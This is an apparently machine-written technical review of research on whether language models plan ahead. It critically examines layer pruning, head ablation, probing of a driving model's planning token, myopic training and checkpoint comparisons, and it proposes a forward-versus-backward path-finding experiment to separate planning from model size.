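One way to control for general damage is to remove the same number of parameters as layer removal does, but keep every layer. Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026) did this with three models that answer questions about images in *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*. They either shortened the language part of each model by deleting whole layers, or thinned it by deleting attention heads and MLP units within the layers. With 15% removed and no retraining, LLaVA-v1.5-7B kept 90.87% of its average score when thinned and 72.22% when shortened. For the other two models, the gaps were 4 and 2 points.

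The averages combine tests with very different results. MMMU has mostly multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, MathVista has mathematical questions about images, and GQA has open questions about what an image shows. The table gives the change in points after 15% was removed.

| Model | MMMU, thinner | MMMU, shorter | MathVista, thinner | MathVista, shorter | GQA, thinner | GQA, shorter |
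|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | −2.7 | −2.4 | −3.6 | −11.9 | −2.6 | −19.8 |
| Mini-InternVL-4B | −0.5 | +0.4 | −14.9 | −31.2 | −4.1 | −10.2 |
| Bunny-3B | −3.2 | −0.3 | −2.4 | −7.0 | −2.9 | −25.3 |

Removing layers was no worse than reducing width on MMMU but much worse on MathVista. MMMU is a poor test of damage, because LLaVA still scored 25.8 on it after losing 60% of its parameters, while scoring nearly zero on every other test. A better example of layer removal doing no more harm than width reduction is a multiple-choice science test, where Mini-InternVL scored 93.3 intact, 93.1 with layers removed and 93.0 with width reduced.

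Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning needs a long sequence of transformations, which deleting layers cuts short. The MathVista results fit that account, but the GQA results fit it less well. GQA answers are usually a word or a short phrase, so the model has no long answer to plan and few steps in which errors could build up. Yet two of the three models lost more points on GQA than on MathVista when layers were removed. Having to produce an answer instead of picking one from a list seems to matter at least as much as the number of steps.

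Huang and colleagues also used different methods to choose what to remove, which confounds the comparison. They chose layers by Block Influence, which measures only how much a layer changes the direction of the hidden state. They chose heads and MLP units by estimating how much each one affected the model's loss on sample questions. The thinner models may have done better partly because effect on loss is a better guide to what can be removed. Comparing random removals of both kinds, matched for size, would separate the effect of the selection method from the effect of removing layers rather than heads and MLP units.

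Retraining reversed the result for moderate cuts. With up to 30% removed, the shortened models recovered slightly better than the thinned ones, but with 45% or more removed, the thinned models usually did better. Huang and colleagues attribute the early damage to the fact that, after a deletion, a layer receives states unlike those it was trained on, which training can repair. If they are right, much of the loss seen immediately after removing a layer comes from the mismatch between its neighbours.

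### What retraining brings back

Shrestha and colleagues removed seven or eight layers, then trained all the remaining weights on the intact model's solutions to the GSM8K training problems, which gave the pruned models ample opportunity to recover.

| Model | Intact | Pruned | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% |

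The training restored most of the performance that Qwen and Llama had lost to pruning. The deleted layers were still missing, but the remaining layers had learned to do much of what they did. A score of 0.9% right after removal is therefore a poor guide to what only the deleted layers could do.

The remaining gap may exist because a shorter model has fewer parameters and fewer steps of computation for every task, or because it had too little training. Shrestha and colleagues tested a public Llama model that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After they trained it further, it solved only 23.9% of GSM8K and was still poor at one-token arithmetic. The model's developers, however, report better results after extra training on mathematics and code.

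Wang and colleagues retrained their models on up to 10,000 worked solutions, which helped but didn't restore the benefit of longer thinking. As a rough measure of planning in the written text, they used another model to count the subgoals in s1.1-7B's AIME24 solutions. The intact model averaged 5.0 subgoals per solution. The average fell to 2.4 when one layer, chosen by Block Influence, was removed, and rose to 4.1 after retraining. Subgoal setting mostly recovered but accuracy didn't, so a lack of explicit planning is unlikely to be the retrained model's main problem.

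After Wang and colleagues removed two layers by the same rule, Qwen3-8B also got stuck repeating itself in all of its answers, up from 10% when it was intact. Retraining stopped the repetition almost completely but didn't restore the model's ability to solve the problems.

### Chosen heads and random heads

Removing attention heads does less damage than removing layers, so researchers can more closely compare heads that a theory picks out with heads picked at random. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored heads by how their activity changes together as a model writes. A high score means pairs of heads jointly carry information that neither carries alone, and a low score means both carry the same information. High-scoring heads were most common in the middle layers.

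The researchers then removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT in three orders. Removing the highest-scoring heads first reduced accuracy most, a random order reduced it moderately, and removing the lowest-scoring heads first reduced it least. The comparisons use equal numbers of removed heads, so general damage from losing heads can't explain the difference. The heads' location might explain it, because the high-scoring ones cluster in the middle layers. Removing random heads from those layers would test whether the score predicts the drop in accuracy better than location alone. Even if it does, a head that combines information isn't necessarily planning, since adding two numbers also requires combining information.

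Zhang and colleagues also measured how far skipping an early layer $s$ disturbs what a later layer $\ell$ adds. With $\bar u_\ell$ for the addition after the skip,

$$D(s,\ell) = \frac{\lVert u_\ell - \bar u_\ell \rVert}{\lVert u_\ell \rVert}$$

One version of the experiment skipped the layer only while the model read the prompt and restored it before the model began to write. Later computation still changed, most when the skipped layer was in the middle. This version is closer to a test of planning, because skipping the layer can affect the answer only through states that the model formed while reading. But those states also hold the question, and a model that has misread the question will compute different things whether or not it plans. The measure $D$ also doesn't show whether the change made the answer worse.

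### The planning token of a driving model

Unlike these studies, *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (Babu, Coors and colleagues, 2026) reads plans from the layers it removes. It uses ORION, a driving model built around a 32-layer language model. ORION turns camera images into tokens and adds one special token at the end. The hidden state of that token after the last layer is called the planning token, and a separate network, the planner, turns it into a path for the next three seconds. The language model affects the path only through this vector.

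The researchers fed the planning token from each layer to the planner, much as the logit lens feeds a middle layer to the output map. They measured the average distance between the resulting path and the recorded one. The error fell gradually with depth, rose sharply after the 29th, 30th and 31st layers, and reached its minimum of 2.11 metres only after the final layer. However, a linear probe could already identify after the first layer which of six navigation commands applied, such as a turn, with 97.7% accuracy, although the prompt never stated the command. Some of that accuracy may come from similar frames of the same route appearing in both the training and the test data.

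Part of the early-layer error came from a mismatch with the last layer's format, which the planner takes as input. On a separate set of scenes, the planning token from the first layer gave an error of 8.51 metres. A small network trained to translate it into the final format cut the error to 3.47 metres, compared with 2.17 for the last layer. A larger network that read all the first-layer states reached 2.98 metres, but it depended heavily on the image tokens, so it may have computed part of the path itself.

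Babu and colleagues then removed layers in four different orders, without retraining. The full model's error on this set was 2.06 metres.

| Order of removal | Effect on the error |
|---|---|
| Layers that turn the planning token least | About 5% higher after eight removals |
| Layers whose planning token decodes worst | 27% higher after one removal |
| Random order, or a block of late layers | Between the other two |

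The layer with the worst-looking plan was therefore one of the most harmful to remove. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the planner needs the number 2, which the stream already holds. One layer adds 10 as part of an intermediate calculation, and the next subtracts 10. The planner would read 12 instead of 2 if it read the stream between these layers. If a researcher removes the first layer because of that error, the second still subtracts 10 and the planner gets −8.

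How well information can be decoded after a layer isn't a reliable indicator of the layer's importance. The eight layers that Babu and colleagues could remove with little loss of performance include the 31st, one of the three after which the path decodes badly. The other seven lie between the 10th and the 28th, where the navigation command was easy to decode. A probe would have scored well at all seven because the command was already in the residual stream and the layers passed it along.

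The study covers one version of one model, and it compares paths with recordings instead of letting the model drive. But the mismatch follows from how the residual stream works, so other language models should show it too. A probe's score at a layer reflects everything added to the stream up to that point, while the effect of removing the layer depends on what that layer adds and how later layers use it. To connect the two, a researcher could remove one layer and run the probe again at the layers after it. If the probe can no longer decode the plan there, and the model's actions change as they would without the plan, the layer probably helped to produce the plan. If the probe can still decode the plan but the model fails anyway, the removal damaged something else.

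## Separating planning from the size and depth of the model

Larger language models are better at nearly everything, so a plan signal that grows with size may only reflect general skill. For example, Ma and Rui's probe signal for planned rhymes was stronger in Gemma-3-27B than in the 1B model. The larger model may plan more, or it may represent everything more clearly, including the sound of the first line. The probe also has more capacity and more layers to choose from in the larger model. Removing layers doesn't isolate planning, because it damages many abilities at once. A cleaner test keeps the size fixed and varies another factor.

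### Training without foresight

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, removed the part of training that could teach a model to prepare for later tokens. They distinguish two reasons a hidden state might help with later text. In pre-caching, the model does work that is useful only for later tokens. For example, it might work out who the murderer is in a detective story before that helps with the next word, and store the answer for the last chapter. Breadcrumbs are features that help with the next word and happen to help later too. If a model recognises a sea story while predicting the next word, later positions can use the same fact.

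Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which is the penalty for giving the real next token a low probability. A transformer uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position, but it helps to treat the weights at position $i$ as a separate copy, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the gradient that guides training is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

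The first sum trains each position for its own prediction. The second trains earlier positions to help later ones, and only this part can reward pre-caching. Wu and colleagues dropped it and called the result myopic training. Position 12 can still attend to the state at position 5 and learn to make better use of it, but an error at position 12 no longer changes how the model computes that state. The cost of losing foresight is the myopia gap:

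$$\text{myopia gap} = \ell_{\text{myopic}} - \ell_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The first experiment used a task that should reward pre-caching. The model receives a series of random numbers $x_n$. At each position it must usually repeat the current number, but with probability $p$ it must instead output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers. A two-layer network would struggle to compute ten sines at once, so it should compute each sine when the number arrives and add them up when the sum is required. The table gives the loss divided by $p$. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

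| Training | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0074 | 0.0030 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| Myopic | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.10 |

The ordinary model learned to pre-cache even when $p$ was 0.01 and about 90% of the sines ($0.99^{10}$) went unused. After the first layer, a linear probe recovered the sine of ten times the current number. The probe could not have computed this from the number itself, because the two have almost no linear relation.

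Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 64-token sequences of English text. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, a gap of 0.12. A version that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Context therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and 1.93 with myopic training, so breadcrumbs alone gave about 94% of the benefit.

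They also trained a model to optimise only its current prediction, with all its past states taken from the finished ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model seems to lose very little accuracy on its current prediction by improving later ones.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of size by fine-tuning eight open Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, in both ways. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with size. They conclude that pre-caching matters little in small models and more in large ones. But all eight models started from ordinary pretrained weights, so the larger gaps suggest that the larger models had come to rely on pre-caching. They don't show whether those models could have reached the same loss without it. Larger models may also benefit more from context in general. Dividing each gap by the loss the same model would have without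 any context would show whether pre-caching grows faster than this general benefit.

The two GPT-2 models had the same size, data and architecture but different final losses, and a model with a higher loss might show weaker plan signals just because it is less skilled. Part of the gap may also come from harder optimisation, since the proof that myopic training finds the intended solution assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

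The myopia gap doesn't measure planning either. The sine task produces a gap even though the model only stores a value for later use, without forecasting any output. A plan may also leave no gap. If a line of verse ends in "rabbit", the words before it usually lead up to "rabbit", so a model that has worked out the ending can also predict those words better. Training each position only for its own next token would therefore reward such a plan. This makes a small gap in English weak evidence against planned rhymes.

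### Equal models, different objectives

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained two models with the architecture of the small version of GPT-3, one on next-token prediction and the other on multi-token prediction. In multi-token prediction, extra output heads also have to predict later tokens from the same last-layer state, which should reward looking ahead. Both models generate text one token at a time, without the extra heads.

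Instead of training a probe for a chosen property, the researchers estimated how much information the prompt's hidden states share with the model's later states. Counting is impossible with raw states, which almost never repeat, so they compressed them first:

1. They collected the states at all prompt positions below the last layer. A second network mapped this whole collection to one of 256 codes and tried to reconstruct the states from the code alone.
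2. A similar network mapped the last-layer state at each generated token to one of 64 codes.
3. They counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed the mutual information from those frequencies:

$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

They then divided each value by the largest in the same experiment, so the results show how information changes with distance but not how much a model plans in absolute terms. In tests on artificial pairs with known mutual information, the method ranked the pairs correctly.

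The first task was to continue strings from an artificial grammar. The shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, and multi-token training slowed the fall only slightly. A model more than twice as large completed the strings almost perfectly but showed the same rapid fall, so greater size did not lengthen the horizon on a task that didn't require a longer one.

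The second task was to find a path through a small network of numbered nodes, given as a shuffled list of connections. The short version has two nodes between start and goal, and the long version has four. Here the information stayed high for later nodes, and in the short version the prompt's states shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, though they note that the last intermediate node is less uncertain. In the short version, only two nodes connect to the goal, while at least four connect to the start, so the list of connections leaves fewer candidates for the last intermediate node than for the first.

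A model without a plan could produce the same contrast between the tasks. In path-finding, the list of connections determines which nodes are correct at every step, so a code that reflects only the list shares information with all the later states. In the grammar task, later tokens depend more on the tokens just before them. Repeating the analysis with codes made from the raw input would show how much of the longer horizon is due to the task itself.

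The researchers also asked whether the prompt's states hold information about a correct path that the model did not take. Each problem has two correct paths and at least one decoy that leads elsewhere. For problems the model solved, they divided the amount of information about the unused correct path by the amount about a decoy.

| Task and training | Paths solved | Unused correct path ÷ decoy |
|---|---|---|
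| Short, next-token | 92% | 7.60 |
| Short, multi-token | 88% | 6.29 |
| Long, next-token | 60% | 1.45 |
| Long, multi-token | 85% | 1.82 |

All the ratios are above 1, but a state that records only which nodes connect directly to the goal would also favour the correct path over the decoy. In both tasks, the model that solved more paths had the higher ratio. Even at a fixed size, the models trained on the two objectives differed in skill, so the ratio may reflect skill. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the objectives overall.

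They also tried ordinary probes on the larger grammar model, but the results were inconclusive. An MLP given all the prompt's hidden states clearly beat chance only for the next token. When it predicted later hidden states, its error was about the same at every distance. Both the input and the targets are very long lists of numbers, which makes such a probe hard to train.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues add that a probe's error depends on how variable its target is. Suppose $X$ is a random whole number from 1 to 10. One target is always 0, and another equals $X$ half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that receives $X$ predicts the first target perfectly and often misses the second, yet $X$ shares no information with the first and about 1.66 bits with the second. This is a good objection to comparing raw errors. It doesn't apply to usable information, which measures how much the state reduces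 a readout's error. For the constant target, that error is already zero without the state, so the usable information is zero. The codes are also limited, since a choice among 256 codes can carry at most 8 bits about the entire prompt.

### One network at several skill levels

The chess network Maia-3 learned to predict human players' moves and takes the player's Elo rating as an input, so its skill can be changed without changing its weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, varied this rating from 700 to 2500 in a version with 23 million parameters and eight layers to investigate where in the network the move is selected.

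Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn and measured the change $\Delta_{\ell,h}$ in the score of one move. The average layer, weighted by the size of these changes, is what Litman calls the causal centre of mass:

$$\text{centre} = \frac{\sum_{\ell,h} \ell\,|\Delta_{\ell,h}|}{\sum_{\ell,h} |\Delta_{\ell,h}|}$$

The main test used forks, moves in which one piece attacks the enemy king and queen at once. The centre moved 0.88 layers deeper from the lowest rating to the highest for knight forks, and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by other pieces. It moved deeper at each of the 18 steps between ratings.

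As the rating rose, the centre also moved deeper for quiet moves that attack nothing, and by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for blunders that leave a piece to be captured. The shift therefore doesn't show that stronger players look further ahead and that looking ahead takes more layers. Growing confidence in a move can't explain it, because the network gave the blunders less probability at higher ratings.

Puzzles are a more direct test of look-ahead. From each puzzle's shift, Litman subtracted the shift for the best alternative move in the same position. The remaining shift was 0.15 layers for checkmate in one move, 0.10 for checkmate in two and 0.12 for checkmate in three, with overlapping confidence intervals. It was 0.10 for long puzzles without checkmate. If the deeper layers were needed mainly for looking ahead, longer solutions should have shifted the centre further. Litman also cites a study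 by Hu, Zhou and Zhang, in which Qwen2.5 models did not use deeper layers for harder mathematics problems.

The centre can move even if the early layers do the same work as before. For example, if a head in layer 2 always changes the score by 0.6, while the effect of a head in layer 5 rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the centre moves from 2.4 to 3.5. Similarly, for knight forks, one head in layer 2 kept a roughly constant effect, while the combined effect of two heads in layers 5 and 7 grew to 30% of the total. One of these two heads attends along the squares a knight can reach, so part of the added depth may come from handling the knight's moves more precisely.

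This design keeps size, weights and board position the same. It shows that computation can move to deeper layers as skill rises, with no sign that longer plans cause the shift. But it doesn't separate planning from skill, because changing the rating changes everything that distinguishes strong human players from weak ones.

### Depth made by copying or repeating layers

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of building a model that applies 36 layers. The dense model had 36 separate layers from the start. The grown model began with four layers and repeatedly copied its middle four, after which the copies trained independently. The looped model had 28 separate layers and ran eight of them twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

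The study measured in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt without changing the weights. Given more text, the grown and looped models reduced their loss more than the dense model, and they also solved more grade-school word problems. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the grown model scored about 7 points higher than the dense one, while the looped model had lost most of its lead.

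In a smaller experiment, the models could learn labels for images either from examples in the prompt or by memorising them in the weights. A grown 12-layer model ended up relying on the prompt about as much as a four-layer model, and more than a dense 12-layer model. So a network's behaviour depends on how it acquired its layers as well as on how many it has.

The location of a mechanism can also depend on that history. Kapl and colleagues traced induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the grown language model descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. Strong heads recurred every four layers because the researchers had copied layers in blocks of four. If the accuracy of a probe for plans peaked at several depths in such a model, copying could be the reason.

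These results don't measure planning, because a model may learn well from earlier text in its context without preparing anything for later. The three models also aren't fully matched. Growing a model took about 26% less training computation, and the looped model had about 2.45 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, with a higher loss than the dense model throughout the text. Each language model comes from a single training run. Still, testing for planned rhymes in these three models would show whether a causal effect at the line break depends on the number of layers applied, the number of separate layers or the way training produced them.

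### One model during training

Researchers can hold a model's size and architecture fixed while its ability grows by comparing checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared checkpoints at eight points, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, for six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The tasks tested whether a model gives the right answer in a set format, in some cases despite distracting cues or a misleading habit, but did not require the model to plan.

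Xun measured three things at each checkpoint. The first was how well a linear probe could identify the answer from the hidden states, and the probe's AUROC was at least 0.99 in every model by step 1,000. The second was how well the model's own output scores identified the answer. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of these scores was 0.52 at step 1,000 and reached 0.91 only at the last checkpoint. The third was whether adding the probe's direction to the hidden state moved the answer more than adding random directions did. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect of the probe's direction was within two standard deviations of the effects of random directions.

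A probe can therefore decode information from a model of fixed size long before the model's output reflects it. But the probe was nearly perfect early in training, when the model's answers were little better than chance, which suggests that the prompt's wording reveals the answer. Running the same probe on the untrained network would test this.

The steering results are weaker evidence than the count suggests. Five of the 48 tests fell outside the band, and about two should by chance. Four of the five were negative effects early in training, and the only positive one, in the largest model at step 8,000, was gone at the next checkpoint. The largest effect was 0.016, while the noise level was 0.029 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 in the largest, so a real effect of that size could go unnoticed in both.

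In the largest model, the push also became weaker relative to the hidden state during training. The hidden state's typical component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so a push of length one was 26 times that component at first and less than half of it at the end. Xun reports that other strengths made no difference either. The paper also claims that the causal effect stays below 0.11% of this component, but this percentage is hard to interpret because it divides a change in output scores by a length in the hidden state, which has different units.

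Comparing checkpoints doesn't control for skill or loss, which both improve with training, or for the amount of data the model has seen. But it does allow a useful comparison of timing. If a plan's causal effect appeared thousands of steps after the rhyme became decodable, and overall loss changed little in between, general skill would be a poor explanation for the effect. Xun's attempt to find a single point at which control emerges was indeterminate both across model sizes and over training. A replication on two OLMo-2 models gave only weak support for the main pattern.

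### A larger model without the causal site

In the rhyme experiments, Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states at the line break. Gemma-3-27B usually followed the new rhyme, but Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, even though it has more than twice as many parameters and more layers (80 to Gemma's 62). This suggests that greater size and depth are not enough to produce a rhyme representation at the line break that causally affects the output.

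Poor rhyming ability is also an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers changed the last word of the first line instead, Llama-3.1-70B followed the new rhyme nearly as often as Gemma did.

The probe results follow model size more closely, with a clear signal in the largest model of each family. Researchers using only probes could have concluded that planning emerges with scale in all three families.

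Size may still matter within a family, though the results for the smaller Gemma models are mixed. The families also differ in architecture, tokenizer and training data, and any of these could determine where a model stores a rhyme. Llama-3.1-70B might hold a plan at another position. The comparison shows that size alone doesn't produce this one mechanism, but it doesn't identify what does.

### A design that would isolate planning

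To isolate planning, researchers would need models of equal size and equal next-token loss that differ only in how much their task requires them to look ahead. A simplified version of the path-finding task could provide such models. Its graph would have a start node with four branches, each two nodes long, and no other connections. Two branches would reach the goal and two would end elsewhere. One model would learn to write the path from start to goal, and an identical model would learn to write the same paths from goal to start.

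The first model has to look ahead. Four nodes touch the start, and it can tell which ones are right only by following their branches to the end. The second model can pick either node that touches the goal and then follow the only connection available at each step. Yet the lowest possible loss is the same for both. Each must spend one bit on the choice between two correct paths, and every later node follows with certainty:

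$$H_{\text{forward}} = H_{\text{backward}} = 1 \text{ bit per path}$$

Both models also use the same vocabulary, maps and path lengths. The forward model will probably take longer to learn, so researchers should compare the models after equal training and again at checkpoints with equal loss.

A probe for later nodes might succeed in both models, since the map determines most of the path. The decisive test would be to change the part of the hidden state that encodes a later node and see whether the model's first step changes. It should change in the forward model if that model uses a plan to choose, but not in the backward model, whose first step doesn't depend on what comes later. Repeating this at several sizes would show whether the difference between the two models grows with size. General improvement in both models could not explain such growth.

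The forward model might also choose well without storing the later nodes, by recording only whether each branch leads to the goal. It would then be using value information instead of a plan. A probe would recover whether a branch reaches the goal but not the path itself, and changing the recorded value would change the first step.
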